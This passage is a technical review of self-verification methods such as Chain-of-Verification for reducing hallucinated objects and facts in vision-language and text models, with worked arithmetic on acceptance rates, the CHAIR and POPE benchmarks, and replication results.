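# Language models that check their own claims by asking follow-up questions, and where the check fails

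## How a model can question its own claims, and how the result is measured

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input. People use these models to caption photographs and answer questions about images such as street scenes and medical scans, but the answers often mention things that aren't in the image. One remedy that requires no retraining is to have the model turn the statements in its answer into questions, answer those questions using the image, and drop or correct any statement that the new answers contradict. The method began with text-only language models, which have to answer the questions from memory. Having the image as evidence should make checking easier, but the model doing the checking is usually the one that made the mistake.

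Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, describe the usual construction. A vision encoder converts the picture into numbers, an alignment network converts those into a form that a language model can process, and the language model writes the text. Developers train the encoder and the language model separately, then train the joined system on captioned images, and finally on instructions about particular pictures. The finished model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, give the probability of each next token as

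*p*(*y*ₜ | *v*, *q*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *v* is the image, *q* is the prompt and the *y*'s are the tokens already on the page. Nothing in this expression makes the image count for more than the preceding words. After "a kitchen with a stove and a", the word "sink" is likely whatever the photograph shows.

A claim is one statement in a model's output that can be true or false on its own, such as "there is a clock on the wall". It is unsupported if the image or the facts do not confirm it. Researchers call an unsupported claim a hallucination, or an object hallucination if it names an object that is not in the picture. Models can also get colours, quantities and positions wrong, but the standard measures count object hallucinations.

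In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) measured how strongly preceding words influence the mistakes of captioning systems. They trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from earlier words alone, then compared both models' predictions with the captioning systems' mistakes. The systems that invented more objects tended to make the mistakes that the words-only model would have made. "Kitchen" often preceded an invented sink, and "laying" an invented bed. Invented objects came late, on average at the sixth word of a nine-word caption.

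The pattern in those short captions from small systems also holds in current models that write whole paragraphs. Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, measured four of these models and found that 3% to 8% of the objects mentioned in the first third of a description were invented, compared with 21% to 41% in the last third. *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap* (2026) also reports that over-reliance on language patterns worsens as the text gets longer. Some of the rise in invented objects may occur because a long description covers the obvious objects first, leaving only small or doubtful ones for the end.

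A short question leaves out most of that text. Chen and colleagues give an example in which LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many of these experiments use, described a wall clock that wasn't in the image. When asked separately whether the image contained a clock, it answered no. Self-questioning depends on this difference between what a model writes in a longer text and what it answers when asked directly.

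### One kitchen, three claims

Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen with a grey refrigerator and bare walls. The model's first answer, the draft, reads: "There is a refrigerator in the kitchen. The refrigerator is white. There is a clock on the wall." The loop then has five steps.

1. Split the draft into claims. Here there is one per sentence. Real drafts pack them tighter: "a white refrigerator under the clock" contains two objects, a colour and a position.
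2. Write a checking question for each claim: "Is there a refrigerator in the image?", "What colour is the refrigerator?", "Is there a clock on the wall?"
3. Answer the questions against the image. Say the answers are "yes", "grey" and "no".
4. Compare each answer with its claim. The first answer agrees with its claim, so that loop closes. The other two stay open.
5. Revise. The colour gets a correction and the clock goes, which leaves "There is a grey refrigerator in the kitchen."

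Had the third answer been "yes", the clock would have stayed in the description, now with a check behind it.

Each step has its own ways to fail. If the first step misses a claim, that claim is never checked. Liu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation*, guard against this by having a text model sort the draft's content into entities, attributes and relations before it writes any questions. The comparison step takes judgement when the answer is more than a yes or no, since "silver" may or may not agree with "grey". Revision can go wrong even after a correct verdict. Wang and Lai built a system that checks each object as the model writes it and bars the word if the check fails. In one kitchen scene, the system barred LLaVA-1.5 from writing "bowl", and the model wrote "bowel" instead.

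### Three ways to ask, three ways to answer

Yes-or-no questions are the easiest to score, and a program can read off the probability that the model assigns to "yes". Their weakness is yes-bias, a model's tendency to answer "yes" whatever the image shows. In 2023, Li and colleagues put such questions to five models, with half of the questions about objects that were not in the image. Three of the models answered "yes" at least 95% of the time and got little more than half of the questions right. A checking question normally restates the claim in positive form, so a model that automatically answers "yes" accepts every claim in its draft.

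A model can't answer an open question, such as the one about the refrigerator's colour, with just "yes", and its answer both shows whether the original claim was right and corrects it if it was wrong. But open questions tend to presuppose something, as "Describe the clock" presupposes that there is a clock, and a model will often describe one that isn't there. According to *Logical Closed Loop* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the details that a model gives for an invented object either belong to something else in the picture or are themselves made up.

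A reversed question starts from the detail and asks for the object. To check the claim that a clock is hanging on the wall, it asks, "Which objects are hanging on the wall?" The question doesn't mention a clock, so the claim passes only if the model names one unprompted. This check can wrongly reject true claims about inconspicuous objects, because the model may name only the most obvious object that fits. Wu and colleagues therefore ask for *all* the objects with a given attribute.

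In the simplest arrangement, the model can still see its draft while it answers the follow-up questions, so the sentence "There is a clock on the wall" is in view when it is asked whether there is a clock. In answer-hidden checking, the model answers in a fresh context that contains neither the draft nor the answer under test. In experiments with a method called Chain-of-Verification, hiding the draft helped on text-only tasks. For objects in images, the gain looks small. Wang and Lai added the written description back to their yes-or-no questions and measured how well the probability of "yes" separated real objects from invented ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell by only 0.006 to 0.027. This is unsurprising if much of the remaining error lies in perception. If the vision encoder represents a coat stand as a person, a model using the same encoder will probably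 make the same mistake in a fresh context.

Having another system answer the questions removes that dependence but introduces that system's errors. *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses a separate object detector to check LLaVA's descriptions of 500 images. Each of the 1,569 object claims took four detector calls, which together added about three minutes to a run of nearly twenty. The check depends on how well the detector recognizes objects, and the detector has trouble with small or half-hidden ones.

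### What an acceptance is worth

Whatever the question and whoever answers, the check ends in a verdict on each claim. Two rates describe it. The true acceptance rate, *a*, is the share of true claims that the check accepts. The false acceptance rate, *f*, is the share of false claims that it accepts. If a share *p* of the draft's claims is true, accepted true claims make up *pa* of the total and accepted false ones (1 − *p*)*f*. The chance that an accepted claim is true is therefore

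*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In a set of 100 claims with *p* = 0.8, *a* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.6, 76 of the 80 true claims and 12 of the 20 false ones survive the check. Of the 88 claims that remain, 76 are true, so precision (the share of the remaining claims that are true) rises from 80% to about 86%. This is a modest improvement, and the check also removes 4 true claims. More than half of the false claims now carry an endorsement that they did not have before.

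The same calculation can be done in odds. Before the check, the odds that a claim is true are 4 to 1. An acceptance multiplies them by *a*/*f*, here about 1.6, which gives 6.3 to 1. If *a* equals *f*, the multiplier is 1 and an acceptance carries no information, however strict or lenient the check is. For example, a checker that accepts 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones rejects 10% of all claims and leaves precision at 80%.

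| Check, applied to 80 true and 20 false claims | True claims kept | False claims kept | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.95, *f* = 0.60 | 76 | 12 | 86% | 67.5% |
| *a* = 0.90, *f* = 0.90 | 72 | 18 | 80% | 50% |
| *a* = 0.50, *f* = 0.30 | 40 | 6 | 87% | 60% |
| *a* = 0.40, *f* = 0.05 | 32 | 1 | 97% | 67.5% |

The third check has slightly higher precision than the first, but it discards half of the true claims. Any report of fewer unsupported claims therefore also needs to give the number of true claims lost.

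Whether the check helps also depends on how accurate the draft is. Suppose the check keeps 95% of true claims (*a* = 0.95) and 60% of false ones (*f* = 0.6). If 95% of the draft's claims are true, the check removes nearly five true claims and two false ones per hundred. It removes equal numbers of each when about 89% of the claims are true, and more true claims than false ones above that level. Wang and Lai found a similar effect. At the same refusal rate, their system removes more real objects from the output of models that invent fewer objects.

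The rate *f* is easier to get wrong than the other rate because it depends on which false claims are tested. A model can easily reject the claim that a kitchen contains a giraffe, but it has already judged the false claims in its own draft likely enough to write. So *f* has to be measured on the model's own errors. Wang and Lai did this by showing LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B only the image and asking each model whether the objects it had invented were there. The models answered no for 44% to 62% of these objects, which puts *f* between 0.38 and 0.56. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Verification Mirage* that, on medical images, models also accept their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models.

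Consistency between a model's answers and its descriptions can be a bad sign. Li and colleagues asked five models yes-or-no questions about objects in images. One of the models, InstructBLIP, had mentioned 664 of those objects in its captions, and it answered "yes" to all 664. They reasonably take this as evidence that yes-or-no answers reflect what the model perceives. But it also means that any invented object among the 664 would have passed a self-check based on these questions.

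### CHAIR, POPE and balanced accuracy

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR, the usual measure for descriptions. It has two forms:

CHAIR-I = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR-S = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

Lower scores are better on both measures. To identify invented objects, a script searches the caption for 80 everyday object types and their synonyms, then checks each one it finds against the annotations in COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs, and against captions that people wrote for the same pictures. The common protocol, which *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) follows, uses 500 COCO images and lets the model write up to 512 tokens about each.

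CHAIR scores depend heavily on how much the model writes. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", CHAIR-S rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. In Wang and Lai's runs, Qwen3-VL-8B has a better CHAIR-I than LLaVA-1.5-7B (9.5% against 14.0%) but a worse CHAIR-S (57.8% against 50.0%). Its CHAIR-S is worse at least partly because its descriptions are more than three times as long, so each has more chances to contain an error.

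The script also mistakes the colour orange for a fruit, "seated" for a seat, and the dog in "no dog" for a dog. Of the 440 invented objects it counted for Qwen3-VL-8B, 127 were errors of this kind. It also misses invented objects that are not on its fixed list. When Wang and Lai checked only listed objects on 500 images from AMBER, another benchmark for descriptions, the listed inventions disappeared, but the unlisted ones rose from 153 to 210 because the model had reworded some of the listed ones. The script does not count wrong colours or positions.

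CHAIR also does not penalize omissions, so a model can avoid hallucinations by describing nothing. Wang and Lai had LLaVA-1.5-7B question itself about each object it mentioned, then rejected the half of all mentions that drew the weakest "yes". CHAIR-S fell from 50.0% to 4.4%, but 425 of the 1,232 real objects were also removed. Rohrbach and colleagues had already noted that missed objects would need a separate measure. AMBER includes one called Cover, which is the share of annotated objects that a description mentions.

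POPE is the yes-or-no test on which Li and colleagues found the yes-bias. It asks six questions about each of 500 COCO images, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects are chosen at three levels of difficulty: at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from objects that usually appear alongside what is in the picture (the adversarial version). The test doesn't require parsing captions, and rewording the question barely changes the score.

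POPE's main score is F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that the model finds. A model that says "yes" to everything scores 50% on the first and 100% on the second, for an F1 of about 67% without using the image. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people re-label all 500 images and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. This imbalance inflates the scores of models that say "yes" too often. When they corrected the labels, the model that had ranked first of 17 by average F1 dropped to tenth.

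Many models now score above 90% on both present and absent objects, so label errors account for many of the remaining wrong answers. *SpecLook* (2026), which describes a system that decides where in an image to look, examined 234 answers marked wrong on POPE. With corrected labels, 137 of them were right, and 41 were removed as ambiguous.

The larger limitation for self-questioning is that POPE, not the model, picks the absent objects. Wu and colleagues' scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B on a 50-image sample of POPE imply that the model accepted 140 of 150 present objects, 11 of 150 absent objects drawn at random, and 40 of 150 absent objects in the adversarial version. So *a* is about 0.93, and *f* is 0.07 or 0.27 depending on the version. Wang and Lai's range of *f* for invented objects starts at 0.38. For a draft with 80% true claims, an *f* of 0.07 gives an expected precision of about 98% after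 the check, while a more realistic 0.5 gives 88%. POPE also involves no description, so a system that corrects descriptions may leave the model's answers unchanged. Wang and Lai's system does, because a bare "yes" or "no" names no object for it to check.

Balanced accuracy measures the check itself. It is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, or (*a* + 1 − *f*)/2. A checker that accepts everything in a draft that is 80% true gets 80% on ordinary accuracy but 50% on balanced accuracy, the same as one that rejects everything. This is why Jin and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy for comparing methods. A checker can always lower *f* by rejecting more answers, but balanced accuracy also penalizes it for rejecting correct ones.

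It still treats both errors as equally bad, although they seldom are. The first and last checks in the table both score 67.5%, but one keeps nearly every true claim and most of the false ones, while the other keeps only one false claim and discards 48 true ones. A person who wants a rich description of a holiday photograph would choose the first, and a radiologist might well prefer the second, so *a* and *f* need to be reported separately.

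## Chain-of-Verification answers its questions without seeing the draft

The loop in the kitchen example comes from work on text. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a language model draft an answer, write questions about the facts in the draft, answer those questions and revise the draft. Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) uses no image, search engine or second model.

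Earlier methods used inconsistencies between a model's answers to detect errors. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul and colleagues, 2023) samples several answers to the same prompt and flags statements on which they disagree. In LM vs LM (Cohen and colleagues, 2023), one language model cross-examines another and looks for contradictions in its replies. On question-answering tasks, these contradictions were a better sign of error than the model's confidence. Agrawal and colleagues looked for invented references by asking about them directly and indirectly. CoVe also uses the answers to rewrite the draft.

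### What the model can see at each step

CoVe has four steps, and the first is an ordinary draft. In an example from Dhuliawala and colleagues, a user asks for politicians born in New York, and ChatGPT lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others. Next, the model receives the request and the draft and plans a checking question for each name, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" It then answers the questions, placing Clinton's birth in Chicago, Trump's in Queens and Bloomberg's in Boston. Finally, it gets the draft back with the questions and answers, and writes a new list that keeps Trump and leaves out Clinton and Bloomberg.

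The experiments used Llama 65B, an open model not trained to follow instructions, so the researchers put worked examples in each prompt and let the model continue the pattern. They gave it no question templates, so both the facts tested and the wording of each question came from the model. They tried four versions of the method, which differ in what the prompt contains when the model answers a checking question and in how the model compares its answers with the draft.

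| Version | In view when the model answers a checking question | Comparison with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | The request, the draft, and all earlier questions and answers | During revision |
| Two-step | All the questions and any earlier answers, but not the draft | During revision |
| Factored | That question only | During revision |
| Factor+revise | That question only | In a separate prompt for each question, before revision |

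The joint version needs the fewest prompts, but the model is more likely to repeat its own errors because the draft is still in its context. If the draft lists Clinton among politicians born in New York, for example, the model is more likely to answer "New York" when asked where Clinton was born. The two-step version answers the questions in a separate prompt without the draft, although a wrong answer to one question can still influence the next. The factored version answers each question in its own prompt, which takes many more model calls, but they can run in parallel.

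The model needs the draft again to compare it with the new answers. In the factored version, the revision prompt presents these answers as coming "from another source", and its worked examples keep only what both the draft and the answers support. Factor+revise adds a prompt for each question, containing the original fact, the question and the answer. The model labels the fact consistent, inconsistent or partially consistent, then uses the labels to revise the draft.

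The paper's example of an inconsistency shows how the comparison can go wrong. In it, the draft includes the claim that the Mexican-American War followed the US annexation of Texas in 1845. The checking question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, the answer is 1836, and the researchers want the model to flag a conflict. But both dates are right, because Texas seceded in 1836 and joined the United States in 1845. The question is about a different event from the one in the claim, so the check would reject a true statement.

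### Fewer wrong names, and fewer right ones

For the first test, Dhuliawala and colleagues wrote 56 questions of the form "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" and took the correct names from Wikidata, a public database. Each question had about 600 correct names, but Llama's drafts listed only three or four names, most of them wrong. The table gives the average number of names per answer.

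| Wikidata lists | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.59 | 2.95 | 0.17 |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.32 |

The two-step version more than doubled precision, from 0.17 to 0.36. It also lost more than a third of the correct names, which the researchers call a relatively small loss. If the revised lists only drop names, the check accepted 64% of the correct names (*a* = 0.64) and 23% of the wrong ones (*f* = 0.23), so acceptance multiplies the odds that a name is right by about 2.8. This is useful, but most of the names in the drafts were wrong, so nearly two thirds of the surviving names were still wrong.

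Two-step surprisingly beat factored, even though factored isolates the questions more completely. Over all 56 questions, both versions kept about 21 correct names, but two-step left about 38 wrong names, compared with 44 for factored. A difference of six names is too small to show that one version is better.

On a harder set of 55 questions made from Wikipedia categories, such as "Name some Mexican animated horror films", precision was 0.12 for the draft, 0.15 for the joint version, 0.21 for two-step and 0.22 for factored. The published counts for two-step, 0.50 correct and 0.52 wrong names per answer, would give a precision of 0.49 rather than 0.21, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. Still, both versions that hide the draft beat the joint version on both sets of lists, which supports the argument about copying. It is still unclear whether the model also needs to answer each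 question in isolation. Hiding answers helped little with medical images, where Jin and colleagues found that it lowered the false acceptance rate from 55.8% to 52.8%.

A third test shows that CoVe can add correct answers as well as delete wrong ones. MultiSpanQA contains questions with several short answers, such as who invented the first printing press and in what year. On 418 of these, the factored version raised precision from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall, the share of expected answers that the model gave, from 0.38 to 0.46. Deleting answers can't raise recall, so the model must have added correct ones while revising.

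### Biographies: half a fact lost, almost four errors removed

The largest gain came on biographies. Dhuliawala and colleagues scored them with FActScore, a measure by Min and colleagues that splits a text into single facts and uses a language model to check each one against reference documents. The score is the share of facts that the documents support. Multiplying it by the average number of facts per biography gives a rough count of supported facts, and the remaining facts are unsupported.

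| Biographies | FActScore | Facts | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Factor+revise removed an average of about 3.8 unsupported facts and only half a supported one from each biography. It accepted nearly all the true facts (*a* is about 0.95), a much better tradeoff than on the Wikidata lists, but it also accepted about half of the false ones (*f* is about 0.48).

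Most of the improvement on biographies came from steps other than hiding the draft. Adding questions and answers with the draft still in view raised FActScore by 4.9 points. Hiding the draft, as the factored version does, added 2.9, and a separate comparison prompt added 7.7. That prompt also brought supported facts back up from 7.5 to 8.8. Without it, the model seems to have dropped true facts during revision even though the answers did not contradict them.

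The revised biographies are about a quarter shorter, and errors in image descriptions tend to be more common towards the end, so cutting the text might have produced some of the gain. To test this, the researchers cut biographies by another model, Llama 2 70B Chat, to ten sentences. Its score rose only from 41.3 to 42.7, so length alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 15.5 points.

### Why 17% and 70% are not comparable

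Dhuliawala and colleagues argue that Chain-of-Verification works because short questions are easier to answer correctly than questions that need long answers. They report that only about 17% of the names in Llama's Wikidata lists were correct, but that it answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly. The first figure is the share of listed names that were correct and the second is the share of questions answered correctly, so comparing them doesn't show that the same facts became four times as reliable when the model considered them one at a time.

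The 17% is the share of listed people who belong on the list, while the 70% is the share of questions answered correctly, whether or not the answer keeps the person on the list. If a model lists Clinton among politicians born in New York and then correctly gives her birthplace as Chicago, the listing lowers the first percentage and the answer raises the second.

Writing the list also requires the model to recall people born in a given city, while answering a checking question requires it to recall one person's birthplace. Most people would find the second task easier too, since they can say where a friend was born but would struggle to name five politicians from that town. A model could know every relevant birthplace and still write a bad list if it could not search that knowledge by city.

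The 70% figure also doesn't show how well the check separates right names from wrong ones. Since 83% of the listed names were wrong, a rule that rejected every name would give the right verdict 83% of the time. A wrong answer can also lead to a right verdict. For example, if the model said Clinton was born in Denver, she would still come off the list. The estimates of *a* and *f* from the lists are better evidence. They show that direct questions expose many of the errors Llama makes when it writes a list, but not that its knowledge of any one fact has improved.

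### "Where was he born?" works better than "Was he born in Boston?"

Even without the draft, the prompt still contains the draft's claim if the verification question repeats it, as in "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" An open question such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" avoids repeating the error.

Dhuliawala and colleagues compared open and yes-or-no questions on the Wikipedia-category lists. With factored answering, open questions gave a precision of 0.22, yes-or-no questions 0.19, and a fixed template that asked whether each name answered the original question 0.16. In the joint version, open and yes-or-no questions both gave 0.15. This is consistent with open questions helping by keeping the claim out of view, since the joint version includes the draft anyway. But the evidence is thin. The revised lists contained about two names each, so a difference of 0.03 over 55 questions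 amounts to three or four names.

In some exchanges, ChatGPT gave a fact correctly but still said yes to a question that misstated it. It gave the birth date of Fumio Kishida, the former Japanese prime minister, as 29 July 1957, but said yes when the researchers asked whether he was born on 27 July. When asked an open question, it said John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Washington. It then agreed that he was born in Boston, and in the same reply named the Washington hospital where he was born. Image-checking systems such as TACO, by Liu and colleagues, nevertheless use yes-or-no questions.

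### The gain shrinks on newer models

The closest replication was less favourable to CoVe, which lowered the factuality score in seven of eight comparisons. In *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the factor+revise version on two sizes of Llama 3.1 as a comparison for their own system. They used four sets of prompts that call for long factual answers, one of them biographies, and asked the models to include as much specific detail as possible. The 70-billion-parameter model's score rose by 0.6 points on biographies and fell by up to 2.5 points on the other three sets. The 8-billion-parameter model's score fell on all four sets, by between 3.8 and 19 points.

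Chen, Li and colleagues scored answers with the F1 version of VeriScore, which rewards both precision and recall. A biography needs 43 supported claims for full recall. They found that CoVe's precision was high, but its answers were often shorter, which reduced recall. GPT-4o, used as a judge, also chose the plain 70B model's answers over the CoVe versions in about two thirds of cases.

Much of the disagreement with the 2023 result comes from the choice of measure, because FActScore does not count what a biography leaves out. If the 43-claim target is applied to the biographies from Llama 65B, the draft has a precision of 0.559 and a recall of 9.3/43, or about 0.22, for an F1 of 0.31. After factor+revise, precision is 0.714 and recall is about 0.20, for an F1 of 0.32. Precision rises by 15.5 points, but F1 rises by less than one. This is close to the change from 37.1 to 37.7 that Chen, Li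 and colleagues measured on biographies with the 70B model, although the two measures count claims differently. The choice of measure does not explain the large losses with the 8B model, but a small model may be worse at revising a long text without removing correct material.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested CoVe on nine models. Most of the tasks involve mathematics, code or other reasoning, but HotpotQA, which asks questions that combine several facts, is closer to CoVe's original purpose. On HotpotQA, the change in accuracy ranged from −8.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B to +13.7 for QwQ-32B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 all started near 90% and changed by less than a point, which is less than one question out of the about 100 in each task.

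Strong models may gain so little because they have few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to spoil. On HotpotQA, CoVe corrected 52.1% of Claude's wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of its right ones. Claude already answered 88.3% of the questions correctly, so per 100 questions CoVe would fix about 6.1 answers and spoil about 5.9. A model with the same two rates that started at 60% would gain about 17 points.

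Average accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose much more, from 18.6% to 37.4%, but this gain is harder to interpret. GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The lower starting score suggests that many first answers failed for some reason other than a lack of knowledge, such as their format, which a second attempt could fix without checking any facts.

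Hiding context can also make a check useless. In one example from Tie and colleagues, two friends want to buy a cake for 6 euros, and the model has to work out how much one of them must contribute. One checking question is whether the price is confirmed to be 6 euros. The price appears only in the original problem, so the model answers that it can't confirm it without more context. Unlike questions about birthplaces, questions about a word problem often don't make sense by themselves.

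Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, also used CoVe as a comparison on reasoning tasks, with eight models of up to 120 billion parameters. They report that existing self-correction systems can introduce more errors than they correct when the model has no outside information about which answers are wrong. None of these studies covers the frontier models of late 2026. Those models make fewer factual errors on easy questions, so CoVe has less to correct there, but it could still help with their errors on obscure facts.

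### Training a model to question itself

A model can also be trained, rather than prompted, to run the loop. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, train models to question their own answers and to decline to answer when the answers conflict. To build a training example, they have the model answer a trivia question, then a checking question without seeing its first answer. The model then answers the original question again, this time seeing the checking question and the answer it gave to that question. A larger model writes the checking question and judges whether the two answers to the original question agree.

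Many of these examples contain false statements, and ordinary training would teach the model to repeat them. The researchers leave the wrong answers in the text but exclude them from the training objective, so the model learns to respond to errors without learning to produce them. They also keep only examples in which a correct answer passed the check or a wrong one failed it.

On TriviaQA, the version that excludes everything up to the last false answer cut Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers from 22.0% to 10.0% of questions, while its correct answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.7%. For Llama 3.1 8B, wrong answers fell from 14.8% to 9.7% and correct ones from 79.9% to 75.8%. Llama lost about four correct answers for every five errors it avoided, a worse exchange than Gemma's. The check is separated from the first answer only in the training data. After training, the model writes the whole sequence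 in one pass, so the first answer is in its context during the check, as in CoVe's joint version.

The training data also has to suit the model. Gemma-2-9B declined only 1.5% of questions after training on examples from Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 15.3% after training on its own. Altinisik and colleagues suspect that model families represent uncertainty differently. Another, simpler reason may be that one model's mistakes are a poor guide to what another doesn't know.

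### Looking up the answers

A model can't use CoVe to correct an error if it doesn't know the right answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues concede that the model's own abilities, including its ability to recognise what it knows, limit the improvement. If it has learned a wrong birthplace, a fresh prompt will probably produce the same one. When writing biographies, CoVe scored 71.4 overall against 61.6 for PerplexityAI, a system that searches for documents, but PerplexityAI did better on very rare facts. The researchers expected CoVe to improve if it could look up its answers.

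CoVe's scores rose in all eight comparisons when Chen, Li and colleagues gave it retrieved passages during the checking step. But the model scored even higher in all eight when it received ten retrieved passages before writing anything and did no checking afterwards, for example 43.8 against 38.2 on biographies with the 70B model. Supplying evidence early lets the model include facts it would otherwise have left out, whereas a check can only work on what the draft already mentions and may shorten it further.

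Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025), in *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, reached a related conclusion with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their questions come from QUEST, the collection behind CoVe's Wikipedia-category lists. The model proposes candidate answers and cites documents for each, then judges every candidate separately using only the cited documents. This check, combined with a first prompt that asks for evidence and reasoning in a fixed format, raised F1 by 0.16 over the previous best result. However, improving the first prompt could provide most of the benefit of checking. They also found correct answers missing from the benchmark's answer key, so some names counted as wrong in the 2023 CoVe experiment may have been right.

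*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2025) describes a system for engineering documents that gives each checking answer a confidence score. If the score is low, the system retrieves more documents and answers the question again. If it still can't verify a claim, it flags the claim for the user to review, so it doesn't have to delete a possibly true claim or endorse a possibly false one.

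Retrieval brings its own errors. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that combine language models with document search, points out that a check can't correct a claim if the relevant document is missing from the collection. It also describes models attaching irrelevant evidence to a claim because the output format requires a citation. A reader may then trust the claim more than if it had no citation. Checking after the draft also roughly doubles a user's wait.

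A model does not need to search for evidence it already has. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a language model follows CoVe's principle of independent checking by comparing the claims of a tool that scans software for security flaws with the code. A vision-language model can likewise check claims against a photograph, provided that it can identify what the photograph shows.

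## A captioning model is asked about objects it invented, then trained on its answers

Checking a description against the photograph works only if the model is more accurate when answering questions about the photograph than when describing it. Chen and colleagues, who gave the wall clock example, tested this in a pilot experiment. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO images and used CHAIR to find the objects it had invented. They then asked the model about each of these objects, for example "Is there a clock in the image?", and deleted from the descriptions the ones it said were absent. CHAIR-S fell from 49.0% to 36.0% and CHAIR-I from 14.3% to 9.3%.

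They attribute the gap to the earlier words in a long description, which can influence the model more than the image does. If that is right, a model's short answers could be used to choose which of its own descriptions to train it to imitate, without anyone labeling pictures. Chen and colleagues based a training method called OSCAR on this idea, and several other systems use the same gap.

### The model confirmed more inventions than it denied

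The two CHAIR-I scores are enough to work out how often the model denied an invention. Take 100 object mentions, of which 14.3 are inventions and 85.7 are real. The experiment deleted only inventions, so if *x* of them remain,

*x* / (85.7 + *x*) = 0.093

which gives *x* ≈ 8.8. The model therefore denied about 5.5 of its 14.3 inventions, or 39%, and confirmed the other 61%. In the acceptance formula, that is an *f* of about 0.61.

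Wang and Lai found that the same model denied 62% of its inventions on other COCO images. They counted each object once per picture rather than every mention, and they treated any probability of "yes" below 0.5 as a denial. These differences seem too small to explain the whole discrepancy, but the fall in CHAIR-S also suggests a low denial rate in the pilot. Only 65 of the 245 flawed descriptions, or 27%, lost all their inventions. Flawed descriptions in Wang and Lai's run, which had very similar CHAIR scores, contained 1.7 invented objects on average. With a 62% denial rate and independent answers, at least 44% of such descriptions should have lost all their inventions.

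### Nobody asked about the real objects

The pilot's questions covered only objects that CHAIR had already identified as invented, so a program that answered "no" to everything would have reduced both scores to zero. In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance which objects are invented, so the model has to answer questions about every object it mentions and will deny some that are there.

Losing even a small share of real objects matters because there are so many of them. The table shows what would have happened if the model had also denied 5% of the real mentions.

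| Per 100 object mentions | Before the check | No real objects denied | 5% of real objects denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions left | 14.3 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Real mentions lost | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Total errors | 14.3 | 8.8 | 13.1 |
| CHAIR-I | 14.3% | 9.3% | 9.7% |

The check would remove 5.5 invented objects but also 4.3 real ones, so total errors would fall by only 1.2. Losing the real objects would raise CHAIR-I only from 9.3% to 9.7%. If the model denied about 6.4% of real objects, the check would create as many errors as it removed.

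Across four models and two sets of images, Wang and Lai found that models denied between 1% and 9% of the real objects they had mentioned, so the pilot could have been above or below that line. But counting every mention makes the check look worse than it is, because descriptions repeat real objects more often than invented ones. In Wang and Lai's 500 COCO descriptions, LLaVA-1.5-7B named 1,232 real objects and 431 invented ones, counting each once per picture. Invented objects made up 26% of this total, compared with 14.0% under CHAIR-I, which counts repeats. Denying 39% of the invented objects would remove 168 of them, while denying 5% of the real objects would remove 62. By this count, the check would remove more invented objects than real ones even if it denied 9% of the real ones.

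Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, checked both kinds of answer by hand against the images, using 100 short questions for each of two models. LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 94% of the time when it said an object was absent and 97% of the time when it said one was present. For attributes such as colour or number, its "no" answers were right 80% of the time and its "yes" answers 82%. For relations between objects, the figures were 77% and 74%.

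The 94% suggests that few of the objects the model denied were in the images. However, the 100 questions were split across three categories and two possible answers, so each percentage is based on few cases. The 97% also looks too high. In Chen and colleagues' pilot, even if the model had confirmed every real object, only 91% of its confirmations would have been right.

### The preceding text explains only part of the gap

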